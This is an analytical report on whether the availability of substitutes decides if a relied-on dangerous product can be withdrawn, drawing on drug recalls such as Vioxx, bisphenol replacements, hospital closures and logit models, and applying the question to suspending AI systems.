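# Does the availability of substitutes decide whether a relied-on product can be withdrawn?

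## The claim and the terms it uses

Merck (2004) announced in a letter to pharmacists that it was immediately withdrawing its arthritis painkiller Vioxx worldwide, and that patients should ask their doctors about other treatments. Philips Respironics recalled 15 million ventilators and sleep-apnea machines in June 2021, and nearly three years later a US court was still ordering the company to get repaired or new machines to patients. In the meantime, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates drugs and medical devices, warned in its *Recommendations for Recalled Philips Ventilators, BiPAP Machines, and CPAP Machines* that for some patients, stopping use of their machines might be riskier than continuing.

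One explanation for the difference is that Vioxx users had plenty of other painkillers, while Philips users had few other machines. The general claim is that when a product many people depend on turns out to be dangerous, the availability of substitutes decides whether it can be withdrawn. If that is right, it should hold for AI systems too.

### What counts as a withdrawal

A product is withdrawn when the maker, a regulator or the buyer ends its supply or use because of a danger. The withdrawal is a suspension if whoever decides it means it to be temporary or has not settled how it will end. *Withdrawn medicines included in the essential medicines lists of 136 countries* leaves temporary removals out of its count, as do some other studies. This report includes them because users lose the same thing on the day of removal, and often nobody can say yet whether it will be permanent. Alosetron,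 a drug for irritable bowel syndrome, left the US market in 2000 over serious bowel injuries and came back in 2002 for women only (Bindel and Seifert, 2026, *US postmarketed drug removals*).

A relied-on product is one whose sudden loss would harm its users or stop work they need done. A substitute is whatever those users would turn to if the product were gone, whether that is another product, an older method or human labour. A substitute in this sense need not be good. The FDA's suggestions for owners of recalled sleep-apnea machines ranged from a similar machine outside the recall to oral appliances, surgery and sleeping with the head raised. An owner whose only option was to sleep with the head raised would still have lost something.

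Even a good substitute may be of little use when the original is withdrawn. Moving to it has a switching cost, which is the one-off time, money, retraining and risk involved. It may lack spare capacity, meaning room for the extra users or work within the time available. Or it may have a shared fault, meaning the same danger that made people give up the original.

Headlines use "recall" and "withdrawal" for outcomes that leave users in very different positions:

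- In a recall for repair, the maker fixes or replaces the product, and users end up with a working version of it. They go without for as long as the repairs take.
- In a permanent withdrawal, the product goes and nobody plans to bring it back.
- In a phase-out, supply or use ends on a date announced in advance, so users have time to move and rivals have time to expand.
- In a restriction, the product stays, but for fewer people or under tighter conditions.

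Legal definitions differ from these and from one another. Under *Title 21* of the US Code of Federal Regulations, a recall is a removal or a correction, and correction includes repair, relabelling and patient monitoring, so users can keep a product that has been recalled. The same rules reserve the term "market withdrawal" for cases involving a minor violation or none, such as routine stock rotation. In the European Commission's text of *Article 3* of the EU AI Act, a withdrawal prevents an AI system from reaching the market, while a recall brings it back, takes it out of service or disables it. Both EU measures are withdrawals in the wider sense used above.

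Bindel and Seifert instead call a US drug "withdrawn" if the FDA banned it and "discontinued" if the maker stopped selling it. They count 78 withdrawn and 88 discontinued drugs between 1955 and 2026. Many of the discontinuations were commercial and involved no danger, so the claim does not cover them. They also wrongly list Vioxx as banned; the FDA states in *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) that it did not require Merck to act.

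Restriction deserves more attention than it usually gets because it is the most common result when regulators reassess a drug. *Benefit-risk reassessment of medicines* (Bouvy, Huinink and De Bruin, 2016) covers the safety and efficacy reviews that the EU's drug regulator completed from 2001 to 2012. Of 61 reviews that each covered one drug, 39 ended with the drug still on sale under changed conditions, 2 with no change, and 10 with a suspension. In the other 10, the regulator revoked the licence or the maker withdrew the drug before the review ended. The pattern looks similar in France, where the drug bulletin Prescrire named about a hundred drugs to avoid in its reviews between 2013 and 2016, and only about ten of them left the market.

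### Models, agents and providers

An AI model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training on large amounts of data. The models behind chatbots take in text and produce text. The European Commission explains in its answers to questions about the AI Act that a model needs further parts, such as a user interface, to become an AI system.

An AI agent is a system that can take actions as well as answer questions. An agent asked to fix a software bug may read the code, change it, run the tests and try again. The term has no legal definition in the EU, and the European Commission concedes that people use it inconsistently, but people broadly agree that an agent takes in information from its surroundings and carries out actions that can affect them. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) quotes a standard definition that is similar but adds that the agent acts to achieve its goals.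 The distinction matters for substitutes because losing an agent may leave a job half finished, whereas a chatbot's users lose a source of answers.

A model provider is the company that develops a model, or has one developed, and offers it under its own name. Customers commonly use a model over the internet while it runs on computers that the provider controls. The provider can then end everyone's use at once by switching off the service, which Merck could not do with pills that patients already had. Some providers instead publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download, and these are very hard to get back. In *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) puts the weights of the top open models at around one terabyte, which is easy to copy. He also doubts that anyone could verify the deletion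 of every copy of a dangerous model.

### The argument in five premises

Spelled out, the case for the claim runs like this:

1. Whoever decides on a withdrawal compares the product with what its users will have instead.
2. Where good substitutes are plentiful, withdrawal costs users little.
3. Where good substitutes are scarce, withdrawal costs users a lot, and people resist it, delay it or soften it.
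4. This difference weighs more than the strength of the evidence of harm, the decider's legal power, the maker's liability or the money at stake.
5. So whether someone can suspend an AI system depends on whether rival models or people can take over its work.

Merck's letter fits premise 1 well. The company believed it could have kept Vioxx on sale with a new label, but decided against it "given the availability of alternative therapies, and the questions raised by the data". Merck didn't say how much each reason mattered, and it had an interest in looking responsible.

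Regulators make the comparison too. Marchione (2010), in *When is a drug too risky to stay on the market?*, reported for the Associated Press that the FDA had no firm rule beyond asking whether the risks exceed the benefits. The considerations in that report are how serious the illness is, how bad the harm is, how often it occurs relative to the benefits, and whether safer alternatives exist. So premise 1 holds up, but the existence of alternatives is only one of four considerations.

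For drugs, Bindel and Seifert nearly state premises 2 and 3. They argue that in common conditions with many treatments, even an uncommon serious side effect can make one drug replaceable, while in life-threatening conditions with few treatments, doctors and regulators may accept more risk. They offer this to explain why 13 of the 166 removed drugs belong to the same broad family of painkillers as Vioxx, and why far fewer cancer drugs appear than one might expect given their toxicity. But they also point out that companies marketed many drugs in the painkiller family, so there were more to remove, and that heavy use gives rare harms more chances to show up. Either could produce the same pattern even if nobody considered substitutes.

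Premise 3 has a further difficulty. If softened outcomes support it, they should be more common where substitutes are scarce. Bouvy and colleagues found that regulators soften outcomes most of the time, but they broke down their results only by the drug's age and the kind of harm, so the results cannot show whether scarcity affected the outcomes.

The claim depends most on premise 4. Without it, substitutes are one influence among several, which hardly anyone would dispute. Marchione's report describes an awkward case for this premise. In mid-2010 critics wanted the diabetes pill Avandia off the US market, and a new study had found Actos, a rival that works the same way, to be safer. Robert Califf, a heart researcher who had consulted for Avandia's maker, still thought it hard to see how the FDA could push for a withdrawal, because studies of Avandia's risks disagreed with each other. He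 saw the conflicting evidence as the obstacle, even though a substitute was available. Legal power also mattered. The FDA can order a drug off the market, but the maker can fight the order in court, so the agency usually asks for a voluntary withdrawal.

Premise 5 applies the argument to AI, and writers on AI risk already worry about dependence. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) predicts that AI will become prohibitively costly to switch off as it becomes part of essential infrastructure and markets. Barnett lists society's dependence on AI as one way governments could lose the option of restraint, and rates that dependence difficult to reverse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, mention "replacement options" among the things that can keep delegation to AI from becoming permanent loss of control.

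Most of this concerns dependence on AI as a whole, though, and premise 5 is about one system. A rival model might replace a suspended one, but that doesn't help if the danger lies in something all such models share. Then only the human fallback is left, in which people do the work that the suspended system did.

A substitute also would not deal with every kind of dependence. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), which applies a safety engineering method to AI, describes people who know that a system should go offline but refuse to act. Some refuse because critical services would stop, and a replacement would help with that. Others refuse because they would lose revenue, have staked their reputations on the project, or answer to powerful interests that want the system running. Even a good rival model might not remove any of those other reasons.

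### Easy for whom?

People who call a withdrawal easy may mean easy for the users, the maker or the regulator. It is easy for users if they can switch to something else cheaply and safely, for the maker if little revenue and little liability are at stake, and for the regulator if the evidence is clear and the law lets it act.

A product can be easier for its users to give up than for its maker, or the reverse. Vioxx was much easier to give up for most patients than for Merck. The drug had brought in $2.5 billion in 2003, and the company's shares fell 27% on the day of the announcement, according to KFF Health News' *Merck Withdraws Arthritis Drug Vioxx From Market Over Safety Concerns*. In Germany, some drugs have been harder for patients to give up than for the companies that sold them. *“Market withdrawals” of medicines in Germany after AMNOG*, named for a German drug-pricing law, covers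 drugs that companies withdrew after official assessments of their benefit. More than 5,000 patients were taking the epilepsy drug perampanel when it was withdrawn, and about 40,000 had to change insulins when Novo Nordisk withdrew insulin degludec in January 2016. Diabetes experts thought the change of insulin left patients worse off.

The German drugs were not dangerous, so they are not counterexamples to the claim, but they do expose an assumption in it. Premises 2 and 3 are about the burden on users, while someone else may make the decision. The argument works only if that burden affects the decision-maker, through conscience, complaints, lawsuits or lost business. A company that has decided to leave a market can do so even if its users have no substitute.

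### Three readings of "deciding factor"

Calling substitutes the "deciding factor" could mean that they are sufficient for withdrawal, that they are necessary for it, or that they make it faster and more complete. Different observations would refute each of these claims.

If good substitutes are sufficient for withdrawal, then a relied-on product that turns out to be dangerous is withdrawn whenever they exist. One product that stays on sale despite a recognised danger and good substitutes would refute this. The painkiller nimesulide comes close. McNaughton, Huet and Shakir (2014), in *An investigation into drug products withdrawn from the EU market*, found it still available in 15 EU countries, despite evidence that it was more harmful to the liver than other anti-inflammatory painkillers. Spain, Finland, Belgium and Ireland had withdrawn it. A defender of the claim can reply that the EU's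 regulator had reviewed the evidence and judged that the benefits outweighed the risks, with limits on use, so in its view the danger did not call for withdrawal. But patients in all 19 countries presumably had much the same alternatives, so the countries probably differed because their authorities judged the evidence differently. That would count against premise 4, which ranks evidence below substitutes.

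If substitutes are necessary, a relied-on product cannot be withdrawn until its users have an adequate alternative. This claim would be refuted if a product were withdrawn because of a danger while its users had no adequate alternative. Tysabri, a drug for multiple sclerosis, was withdrawn because of a rare but serious side effect, although, as Marchione noted, patients had few other drugs. It later returned under a restricted distribution system. The strict version of the claim fails in this case. A weaker version survives, in which such a withdrawal can happen but will not last, though anyone who prefers it should specify how long a withdrawal would have to last to refute it.

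On the graded reading, substitutes make a withdrawal faster and more complete. Drug withdrawals vary widely in both respects. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs* covers 95 medicines that companies or regulators withdrew because of deaths. Only 26 were withdrawn in every country that had sold them, and 16 stayed on sale somewhere after at least two other countries had withdrawn them. The longest delay was 56 years, from the first reported death from phenobarbital in 1929 to its withdrawal in Sweden in 1985.

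The graded reading is a claim of degree, so no single case can refute it. Refuting it would take a set of products with similar dangers and similarly strong evidence, in which those with good substitutes were withdrawn no sooner and no more completely than the rest. Researchers would have to rate the substitutes before looking at the outcomes, since otherwise they could too easily call a substitute good because the withdrawal went smoothly. The graded reading could also be true while premise 4 is false. Substitutes might speed up every withdrawal by a few months, while the strength of the evidence or the threat of lawsuits decides whether a product is withdrawn at all.

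## What makes something a substitute, and how to measure it

The six conditions below are meant to make it possible to rate a substitute without knowing how the withdrawal went. A product can compete in the same market as the withdrawn one and still fail any of them.

1. It does the same job. Capps, Dranove and Satterthwaite (2003), in *Competition and market power in option demand markets*, imagine a patient who lives far from the region's best heart transplant hospital. With a torn knee ligament, this patient would pay only about $10 to keep access to it, because closer hospitals treat knees well. With congestive heart failure, the figure might be $60,000. The closer hospitals are good substitutes for knee surgery and poor ones for a transplant.
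2. It has spare capacity. Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, describes the arrival of Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro on OpenRouter, a marketplace through which software developers reach many companies' AI models. Gemini scored at the top of several benchmarks, but at first developers could get only an experimental version with a cap on use. They could not have moved all their work to it, however much they liked it.
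3. It arrives in time. Raval, Rosenbaum and Wilson (2021), in *Using Disaster Induced Closures to Evaluate Discrete Choice Models of Hospital Demand*, studied six hospitals that closed suddenly after natural disasters. One of them, Moore Medical Center near Oklahoma City, closed after a tornado in May 2013 and reopened three years later. The reopened hospital was no use to someone who needed a bed that June.
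4. Its switching cost is bearable. A firm that buys AI models directly has to connect its software to each company's interface separately, as Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, point out. A firm that goes through a marketplace connects once. So the same rival model can be a good substitute for one firm and too much trouble for another.
5. It is free of the shared fault. Manufacturers that gave up the plastics chemical bisphenol A often turned to a close relative, bisphenol S, which also acts like the hormone oestrogen. Some painkillers shared Vioxx's risk to the heart, and several AI models may have a fault in common.
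6. Users accept it. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, cost about 90% less than closed models with similar benchmark scores, but Demirer and colleagues found that they had only about a quarter of OpenRouter's traffic in December 2025. Either the benchmarks miss something or users distrust open models, perhaps over privacy or customer support. If it is distrust, the models might do the job perfectly well and many users would still refuse them.

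These are mostly matters of degree, and several can improve with time. A substitute with little spare capacity today may have plenty in six months, and users may have finished retraining by then. Waiting helps only if the danger is mild enough to tolerate in the meantime.

### How much goes at once

Whether a good substitute exists also depends on how much is withdrawn. A withdrawal can cover one version of a product, everything one maker sells, or a whole class of products. Each wider withdrawal removes some of the substitutes that would have been available in a narrower one.

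Two studies of the market for AI models suggest that the closest substitute for one of Anthropic's Sonnet models is another Sonnet. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell, while use of rivals such as DeepSeek and GPT-4o showed no obvious change, according to Fradkin. Demirer and colleagues later found much the same with other new Sonnet models. This evidence is indirect, because both studies examined releases rather than withdrawals. Older versions are also often still running. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found several versions of the same open models in use side by side.

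If Anthropic had to suspend one version of Claude, many users could switch to another. If it had to suspend every Claude model, users would have to move to a rival. If the suspension covered all closed models, only open ones would remain, and users seem reluctant to switch between the two types. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026) estimates how demand shifts when one product's price rises. The response was about 15 times stronger for products on the same side of the open/closed divide than for products on the other side. These figures come from one marketplace and describe reactions to prices. Users who had lost every closed model might switch to open ones in much larger numbers than these estimates suggest.

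Bisphenols have the same structure. If a regulator restricts only bisphenol A, manufacturers can use bisphenol S or F. If it restricts all bisphenols, manufacturers have to use other materials. *Tetramethyl Bisphenol F* lists several that industry has already adopted, including polypropylene and polyethylene.

The products most like the withdrawn one tend to be the best at doing its job, but they are also the most likely to share its fault. A narrow withdrawal may go smoothly because users move to a near-copy, but it may not make anyone safer if the near-copy has the same fault. A wide withdrawal is harder on users but may be the only kind that removes the danger.

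### Where the users go

Economists commonly use two measures of how closely products substitute for each other. Cross-price elasticity is the percentage change in demand for one product when another product's price rises by 1%. The diversion ratio is the fraction of users leaving a product who switch to a particular alternative.

The two can disagree. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, give a case with two alternatives to the same product. One has 10% of the market and a cross-price elasticity of 0.03, and the other has 35% and an elasticity of 0.01. Suppose the original product's price rises by 10%. The smaller alternative's sales grow by 0.3%, which is 0.03% of the market, while the larger one's grow by 0.1%, which is 0.035% of the market. More people moved to the larger one, although its elasticity is only a third as high. To get from elasticities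 to the diversion ratio, one has to bring in market shares:

diversion ratio from j to k = (cross-price elasticity of k × share of k) ÷ (size of j's own-price elasticity × share of j)

For withdrawals the diversion ratio is the more useful measure, but it has to cover all of a product's users. A withdrawal forces all of them to leave, while a small price rise drives away only those who were closest to leaving or who care most about price. In the car market data that Conlon and Mortimer reanalysed, the share of a model's departing buyers who would leave the market altogether was around 30% lower when the model disappeared than when its price rose slightly. A forecast based on price changes would therefore have overstated how many people ended up without a new car.

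Surveys are one way to find out where everyone would go. Britain's competition regulator, for example, asks shoppers what they would do if a store closed. Conlon, Mortimer and Sarkis (2022), in *2022 Federal Trade Commission Microeconomics Conference*, also mention ranked lists, such as those families submit when choosing schools, and experiments that show customers different search results. Real closures are better evidence than survey answers because they show what people actually do. If a hospital with 25% of local patients closes and a neighbour's share rises from 20% to 30%, the diversion ratio to that neighbour is 10/25, or 40%.

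A high diversion ratio does not mean that users are well served. It includes both people who switch gladly and people who switch because they have no choice, and it would be just as high if the alternative were as dangerous as the original product.

### What users lose

The standard logit model of choice gives a rough estimate of what users lose when an option disappears. Each option k has a score made up of a common part, V(k), and a random part that reflects one person's tastes. Each extra dollar of price lowers the score by α, so α is the weight that users give to price. Everyone picks the option with the highest score. If the random parts are independent and follow a particular distribution (the type I extreme value distribution), the share of users who choose option j is

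s = exp(V(j)) ÷ sum of exp(V(k)) over all options

and the average score of a user's best option is, apart from a constant,

ln(sum of exp(V(k)) over all options).

*Discrete Choice Modeling*, a set of lecture slides, turns this second expression into money by dividing it by the value of an extra dollar, which here is α. Now remove option j. The sum loses exp(V(j)), which is a fraction s of the total, so what remains is (1−s) times the old sum. The logarithm therefore falls by −ln(1−s), and the loss per user is

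−ln(1−s)/α.

Capps and colleagues derived the same expression for patients who lose a hospital from their insurer's network.

The loss per user is averaged over everyone choosing in the market, including people who had picked something else and so lose nothing. Dividing it by s gives the average loss among those who had chosen the missing option.

| Share removed (s) | Loss per user in the market | Loss per user who had chosen it |
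|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.105/α | 1.05/α |
| 0.5 | 0.693/α | 1.39/α |
| 0.9 | 2.303/α | 2.56/α |

If α is 0.1 per dollar, the losses in the middle column are about $1, $7 and $23. The share grows ninefold from top to bottom, and the loss grows about 22-fold.

The formula also works for a group of options if s is their combined share, so the three rows could represent one version, one large maker's products, and most of a class. If two makers each have 45% of the market, the loss per user is 0.598/α when either one is withdrawn but 2.303/α when both are. The second figure is almost four times the first because each maker was the main substitute for the other.

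As the last column shows, withdrawing a product with a small share causes little average loss across the market, but the people who had chosen it still lose about 1/α each. A regulator looking only at the market average could easily miss their losses.

The model assumes that the remaining options have unlimited capacity. If they fill up, some users end up with their third choice or with nothing, and the real loss is larger than the model's estimate. It also assumes that users spread over the remaining options in proportion to their market shares. If a product with half the market disappears, an alternative with 20% of the market should get 40% (0.2/0.5) of the displaced users.

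Real users spread out less evenly. Raval and colleagues compared the predictions of eight logit models with what patients did after the six closures. The closed hospitals' local shares ranged from 9.0% for NYU Langone in New York to 50.4% for Sumter Regional in rural Georgia, close to the first two rows of the table. Every model underestimated the flow to the hospitals that received the most patients. In the simplest model, which uses only market shares, the underestimate grew by about 6 percentage points for every 10-point increase in actual diversion. Models that also included travel time and each hospital's general appeal cut this to just under 4 points. Users of AI models also spread unevenly. Lisk used a version of the logit model in which one parameter would be 0 if users spread proportionally between open and closed models, and estimated it at 0.78.

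The two assumptions are likely to fail together. If most users switch to the same alternative, it will reach capacity sooner than the formula implies. A nearly identical product makes the true loss smaller than the formula implies if it has ample spare capacity, but it helps little if it is already full.

### When withdrawal is worth it

The logit loss is calculated from users' choices, so it omits the danger if users didn't know about it when they chose. A decision rule has to include it. Let b be the product's benefit and h its expected harm, per user per year, in any common unit. Let b' and h' be the corresponding values for the substitute. Let c be the switching cost and f the fraction of users the substitute reaches. Users it does not reach get nothing.

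If the product stays, each user gets b−h on average. If it goes, a fraction f get b'−h'−c and the rest get zero. Over one year, withdrawal is better when

f(b'−h'−c) > b−h.

Suppose b=10, h=4, b'=9, h'=1 and c=1. Keeping the product is worth 10−4=6 per user, and the substitute is worth 9−1−1=7 to each user it reaches. Withdrawal is better only if 7f is more than 6, so f must be above 6/7, or about 86%.

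That is a high bar for a substitute that is clearly better than the original. Each user who switches successfully gains 1 and each user left with nothing loses 6, so withdrawal raises the total only if more than six users switch for every one who doesn't. With 1,000 users, withdrawal yields 5,600 if f is 80% and 6,300 if f is 90%, compared with 6,000 for leaving the product alone.

The threshold falls over a longer period because users incur the switching cost only once. Over two years, the substitute is worth 15 to each user it reaches and the original is worth 12, so f needs to exceed only 80%. Over many years, the threshold approaches 75%.

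The rule accounts for all six conditions. How well the substitute does the job determines b', and a shared fault raises h'. Spare capacity, timing and acceptance each limit f, so any one can keep it low. If a substitute has enough capacity for everyone but half the users refuse it, f is at most 50%.

When h exceeds b, the right-hand side is negative, and withdrawal is right even with no substitute at all. If b is 10 and h is 12, users are on average 2 worse off each year with the product than with nothing. So a lack of substitutes is a reason to keep a dangerous product only while it does more good than harm, and anyone who defends a product on that ground still has to show that b is greater than h. This test is about what a decision-maker ought to do, and people may well keep a product that fails it.

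The one remaining exception is that users might move to something even worse. If everyone left the product that does them 2 units of harm a year for one that does them 5, the withdrawal would have done damage. Few people would make that move knowingly, but they might make it if nobody had measured the substitute's harm, h'.

### Regrettable substitution

*The Minderoo-Monaco Commission on Plastics and Human Health* describes a pattern it calls regrettable substitution, in which manufacturers replace a toxic chemical with one nobody had assessed for toxicity, which later turns out to be toxic too. More generally, a substitution is regrettable when the replacement is at least as dangerous as the original.

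Bisphenol A, or BPA, is the standard example. Manufacturers used it in hard plastics, food can linings and the thermal paper used for till receipts. Research linked it to cancers, diabetes and reproductive problems, and from the 2000s various countries banned it from some products, especially baby bottles. "BPA-free" labels are now almost everywhere. *Regrettable Substitutes and the Brain* calls the label deceptive because it does not reveal that a similar chemical may have replaced BPA. In thermal paper, the most common replacement is bisphenol S, or BPS.

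Rochester and Bolden (2015), in *Bisphenol S and F*, reviewed 32 studies of the two main replacements for BPA, bisphenol S (BPS) and bisphenol F, 25 done only in the laboratory and 7 in living organisms. Most of the studies looked at hormonal activity and found that both replacements acted similarly to BPA, with potency of the same order of magnitude, which still allows for considerable differences. *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* puts the average oestrogenic potency of BPS at 0.32 times that of BPA, though in some tests BPS was at least as potent as the body's own oestrogen.

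Hormonal potency also measures only part of the harm. *Bisphenol S in Food Causes Hormonal and Obesogenic Effects* concludes that BPS is probably more toxic than BPA to the reproductive system. But among the bisphenols it compared, BPS seemed the least likely to damage DNA or weaken the immune system. The evidence shows that replacing BPA with BPS fell well short of removing the danger, but not that BPS is worse overall.

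In the worked example, suppose the substitute's harm, h', turns out to be 4, the same as the original's. Each user it reaches then gets 9−4−1=4, less than the 6 they had before, so withdrawal makes things worse even if f is 100%. When the substitute reaches every user, withdrawal is better only if h' is below 2, so a decision-maker who had guessed 1 would have withdrawn the product by mistake.

The mistake is easy to make because years of use often reveal the original's danger, while a new substitute has no such record, so a lack of evidence against it can be mistaken for evidence of safety. *Neuroendocrine Disruption of Reproduction by Bisphenols and Phthalates* warns that researchers still know much less about the biological effects of the replacements than about those of BPA, and that nobody should assume they are safer. The Minderoo-Monaco commission blames weak testing before sale and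 poor detection of harm afterwards. Until both improve, a careful decision-maker would enter h' as a range and check whether withdrawal is still the better choice at the worst value in that range.

### Who bears the harm

A critic can object that these sums treat all users as one person, leaving out who bears the harm and whether they consented to it. A patient who takes a risky painkiller after discussing it frankly with a doctor has accepted the risk in return for relief. Hardly anyone agreed to take in BPA, but *What Does CLARITY-BPA Mean for Canadians?* cites a US study that detected it in 96% of urine samples. The sums also don't show who loses from a withdrawal. At f=90%, withdrawal is better on average, but one user in ten loses the product and gets nothing in return, and those users may be the sickest.

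The rule can still account for much of this if the decision-maker does the calculation separately for each group. Suppose that 3 of the 4 units of harm fall on people who never chose the product, and the decision-maker counts those units double. Then h becomes 7 and keeping the product is worth only 3. If all the substitute's harm falls on its own users, f now needs to exceed only 3/7, or about 43%.

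Separate sums can also support a restriction. Suppose instead that all the harm falls on users who understand the risk. The 90% of users the substitute reaches could switch, and the other 10% could keep the original. This would be worth 0.9×7 + 0.1×6 = 6.9 per user, compared with 6.3 for full withdrawal and 6 for no action.

The reply has a limit, because data cannot settle whether harm without consent should count the same as other harm, twice as much or ten times as much. Some people would refuse to weigh it at all, because they believe no benefit to users can justify imposing a serious risk on others. They would have to cap that risk first, then use the rule only to choose among the options below the cap.

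## Vioxx: a withdrawal with many alternatives

About two million people were taking Vioxx when Merck withdrew it, according to an opening statement in the Senate Finance Committee's *FDA, Merck, and Vioxx* (2005), the record of a November 2004 hearing. They had more than 20 related painkillers to choose from. If premise 2 is right that withdrawal does users little harm when good substitutes are plentiful, losing Vioxx should have done them little harm.

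### What Vioxx offered over older painkillers

Vioxx (rofecoxib) was a prescription nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug (NSAID) for arthritis, acute pain and period pain. Older NSAIDs, such as ibuprofen and naproxen, block two enzymes, COX-1 and COX-2. COX-2 plays a part in inflammation, so blocking it relieves pain. COX-1 helps protect the stomach lining, so blocking it can lead to ulcers and bleeding. Selective COX-2 inhibitors, or coxibs, act mainly on COX-2, and their makers hoped they would relieve pain without causing ulcers. Three coxibs reached the US market: Celebrex (celecoxib), then Vioxx in 1999 and Bextra (valdecoxib) in 2002.

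Coxibs relieved pain no better than older NSAIDs, as Collins, Simon and Tennyson (2013) point out in *Drug withdrawals and the utilization of therapeutic substitutes*, but they caused fewer stomach complications. *Cyclo-oxygenase-2 selective inhibitors and nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*, which draws on pooled randomised trials, gives annual rates of 5.6 perforations, ulcers and bleeds per 1,000 people on coxibs and 13.6 per 1,000 on older NSAIDs.

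Two senior FDA officials, Jenkins and Seligman (2005), noted in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* that Vioxx was the only one of the three drugs proven to cause fewer serious bleeds, and only in comparison with naproxen. A patient with a history of bleeding ulcers therefore had fewer good substitutes than the long list of NSAIDs suggests.

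Many coxib users were not in that position. *Lessons from early large-scale adoption of celecoxib and rofecoxib* reports that in three groups of Australian general practice patients who received a coxib, 37% to 61% had not been prescribed any pain medicine in the previous year. In the US, 35% of the patients least likely to have trouble with older NSAIDs were getting a coxib by 2002, up from 12% in 1999, according to research cited in *Accounting for the increase in NSAID expenditure*.

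### The trial and Merck's reasons

The evidence that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx came from APPROVe, its trial of whether the drug could stop polyps from growing back in the large bowel. About 2,600 patients took either 25 mg of Vioxx a day or a placebo, with treatment planned to last three years. For the first 18 months, the two groups had heart attacks and strokes at similar rates. After that the Vioxx group had more, and over the whole trial its risk was about double that of the placebo group. The trial stopped two months early, as CMAJ (2004) reported, and Merck announced the worldwide withdrawal on 30 September 2004.

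Merck cited the availability of alternatives as one of two reasons in its letter that day. Peter Kim, the company's head of research, repeated this reason to FDA advisers in February 2005, saying Merck had acted "knowing there were alternative therapies", according to KFF Health News' *Return of Vioxx to Market Is Possible, Merck Says*.

Repeating that alternatives were available doesn't prove that this weighed much in Merck's decision, and the company had lawsuits to consider by the time Kim spoke. Still, Merck could have justified the withdrawal by the trial data alone, and it chose to cite the alternatives as well.

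Later in the same letter, Merck warned that nobody knew whether the result applied to other coxibs or to NSAIDs in general. It was therefore advising doctors to consider other treatments without knowing whether some of them carried the same risk.

### Where the patients went

Schneeweiss, Glynn and colleagues (2009) used insurance claims from several US health plans to follow 15,916 regular users who were on Vioxx just before the withdrawal. Of these, 33% switched to Celebrex or Bextra, 17% to an older NSAID without a second drug to protect the stomach, and 1% to an older NSAID with one. About half made none of these switches.

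Teeling, O'Connor and colleagues (2007), in *What therapies have replaced rofecoxib in Ireland?*, used a national prescribing database to follow 5,155 adults who had been on Vioxx for at least three months in 2004 and had no prescriptions for analgesics, the pain relievers outside the NSAID family. In the three months after the withdrawal, 30.2% got no prescription for another NSAID. Over 12 months the figure was 17.9%, so more than 600 people went at least three months without a prescription and then returned to an NSAID. Others had trouble settling on a replacement. During the year, 40.7% received a series of different NSAIDs, and doctors prescribed analgesics to 49.3%. The difficulty of switching painkillers is largely this kind of trial and error. Teeling and colleagues see the figures more favourably, suggesting that the controversy may have pushed doctors to follow prescribing guidelines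 more closely.

Some people stop taking painkillers in any year, so raw figures like these overstate the effect of the withdrawal. In *Large-scale stopping and switching treatment with COX-2 inhibitors after the rofecoxib withdrawal*, Sukel, van der Linden and colleagues (2008) allowed for this by using a Dutch database to compare 6,974 long-term coxib users at the time of the withdrawal with 5,393 people who had a coxib prescription four months earlier. In the first group 48% stopped taking coxibs, compared with 13% in the second, and 16% stopped all painkillers, compared with 5%.

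In the first group, 15% of people taking coxibs other than Vioxx stopped all painkillers, compared with 4% of their counterparts in the second group. Their own drug was still on sale, so a lack of substitutes cannot explain why they stopped. They probably stopped because they or their doctors were afraid.

Collins and colleagues made a similar comparison using a national US household survey. They looked at what 206 people who had taken Vioxx in 2004 were taking in 2005. To show what happens in an ordinary year, they also looked at 288 people who had taken it in 2002.

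| Taking in the following year | 2002 users | 2004 users | 2002 users over 65 | 2004 users over 65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any coxib | 43.0% | 12.5% | 58.3% | 12.5% |
| Older NSAID | 15.7% | 30.4% | 7.1% | 23.4% |
| Analgesic | 3.3% | 5.5% | 5.8% | 11.2% |
| Aspirin or a relative | 4.1% | 4.0% | 10.9% | 5.1% |
| Sum | 66.1% | 52.4% | 82.1% | 52.2% |

The sums count anyone who took two kinds of drug twice, so the true shares may be lower.

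Even in the ordinary year, only 35% of Vioxx users were still taking it the year after. Many people evidently took it for a while and then stopped, so they relied on it less than its sales suggest. This also makes Vioxx a weaker test of premise 2, because if most users coped well, it may be because they had plenty of substitutes or because they had not needed the drug much.

Users over 65 depended on Vioxx more. In the ordinary year, half of them were still taking it 12 months later, and after the withdrawal their total fell by 30 percentage points, compared with 14 for all ages. They are also the most likely to suffer stomach bleeding on older NSAIDs, so the drop was steepest among the people with the fewest good substitutes, as premises 2 and 3 would predict. However, the two groups of older users had only 76 and 64 people.

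Prescription records also miss some of the switching. Pharmacies sell ibuprofen and naproxen without a prescription, so some of the people who seem to have stopped probably bought one of these instead.

### What the switch cost them

The substitutes were cheap, and their manufacturers had ample spare capacity. Medicaid, the US health programme for people on low incomes, paid for 11.4 million prescriptions for older NSAIDs in 2004 and 13.6 million in 2005. It paid an average of about $11 for each in 2005, compared with $103 for a coxib. Claims for older NSAIDs rose by 32% in two Canadian provinces, according to *Trends in prescription claims following the withdrawal of rofecoxib* (2006).

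Schneeweiss and colleagues compared stomach problems in patients who had switched to an older NSAID without stomach protection and patients who had switched to another coxib. Over three months, hospital admissions and endoscopies for stomach trouble rose by 0.3 per 1,000 patients per month more in the older-NSAID group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Outpatient visits for ulcers rose by 5.2 per 1,000 patients per month more in that group, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

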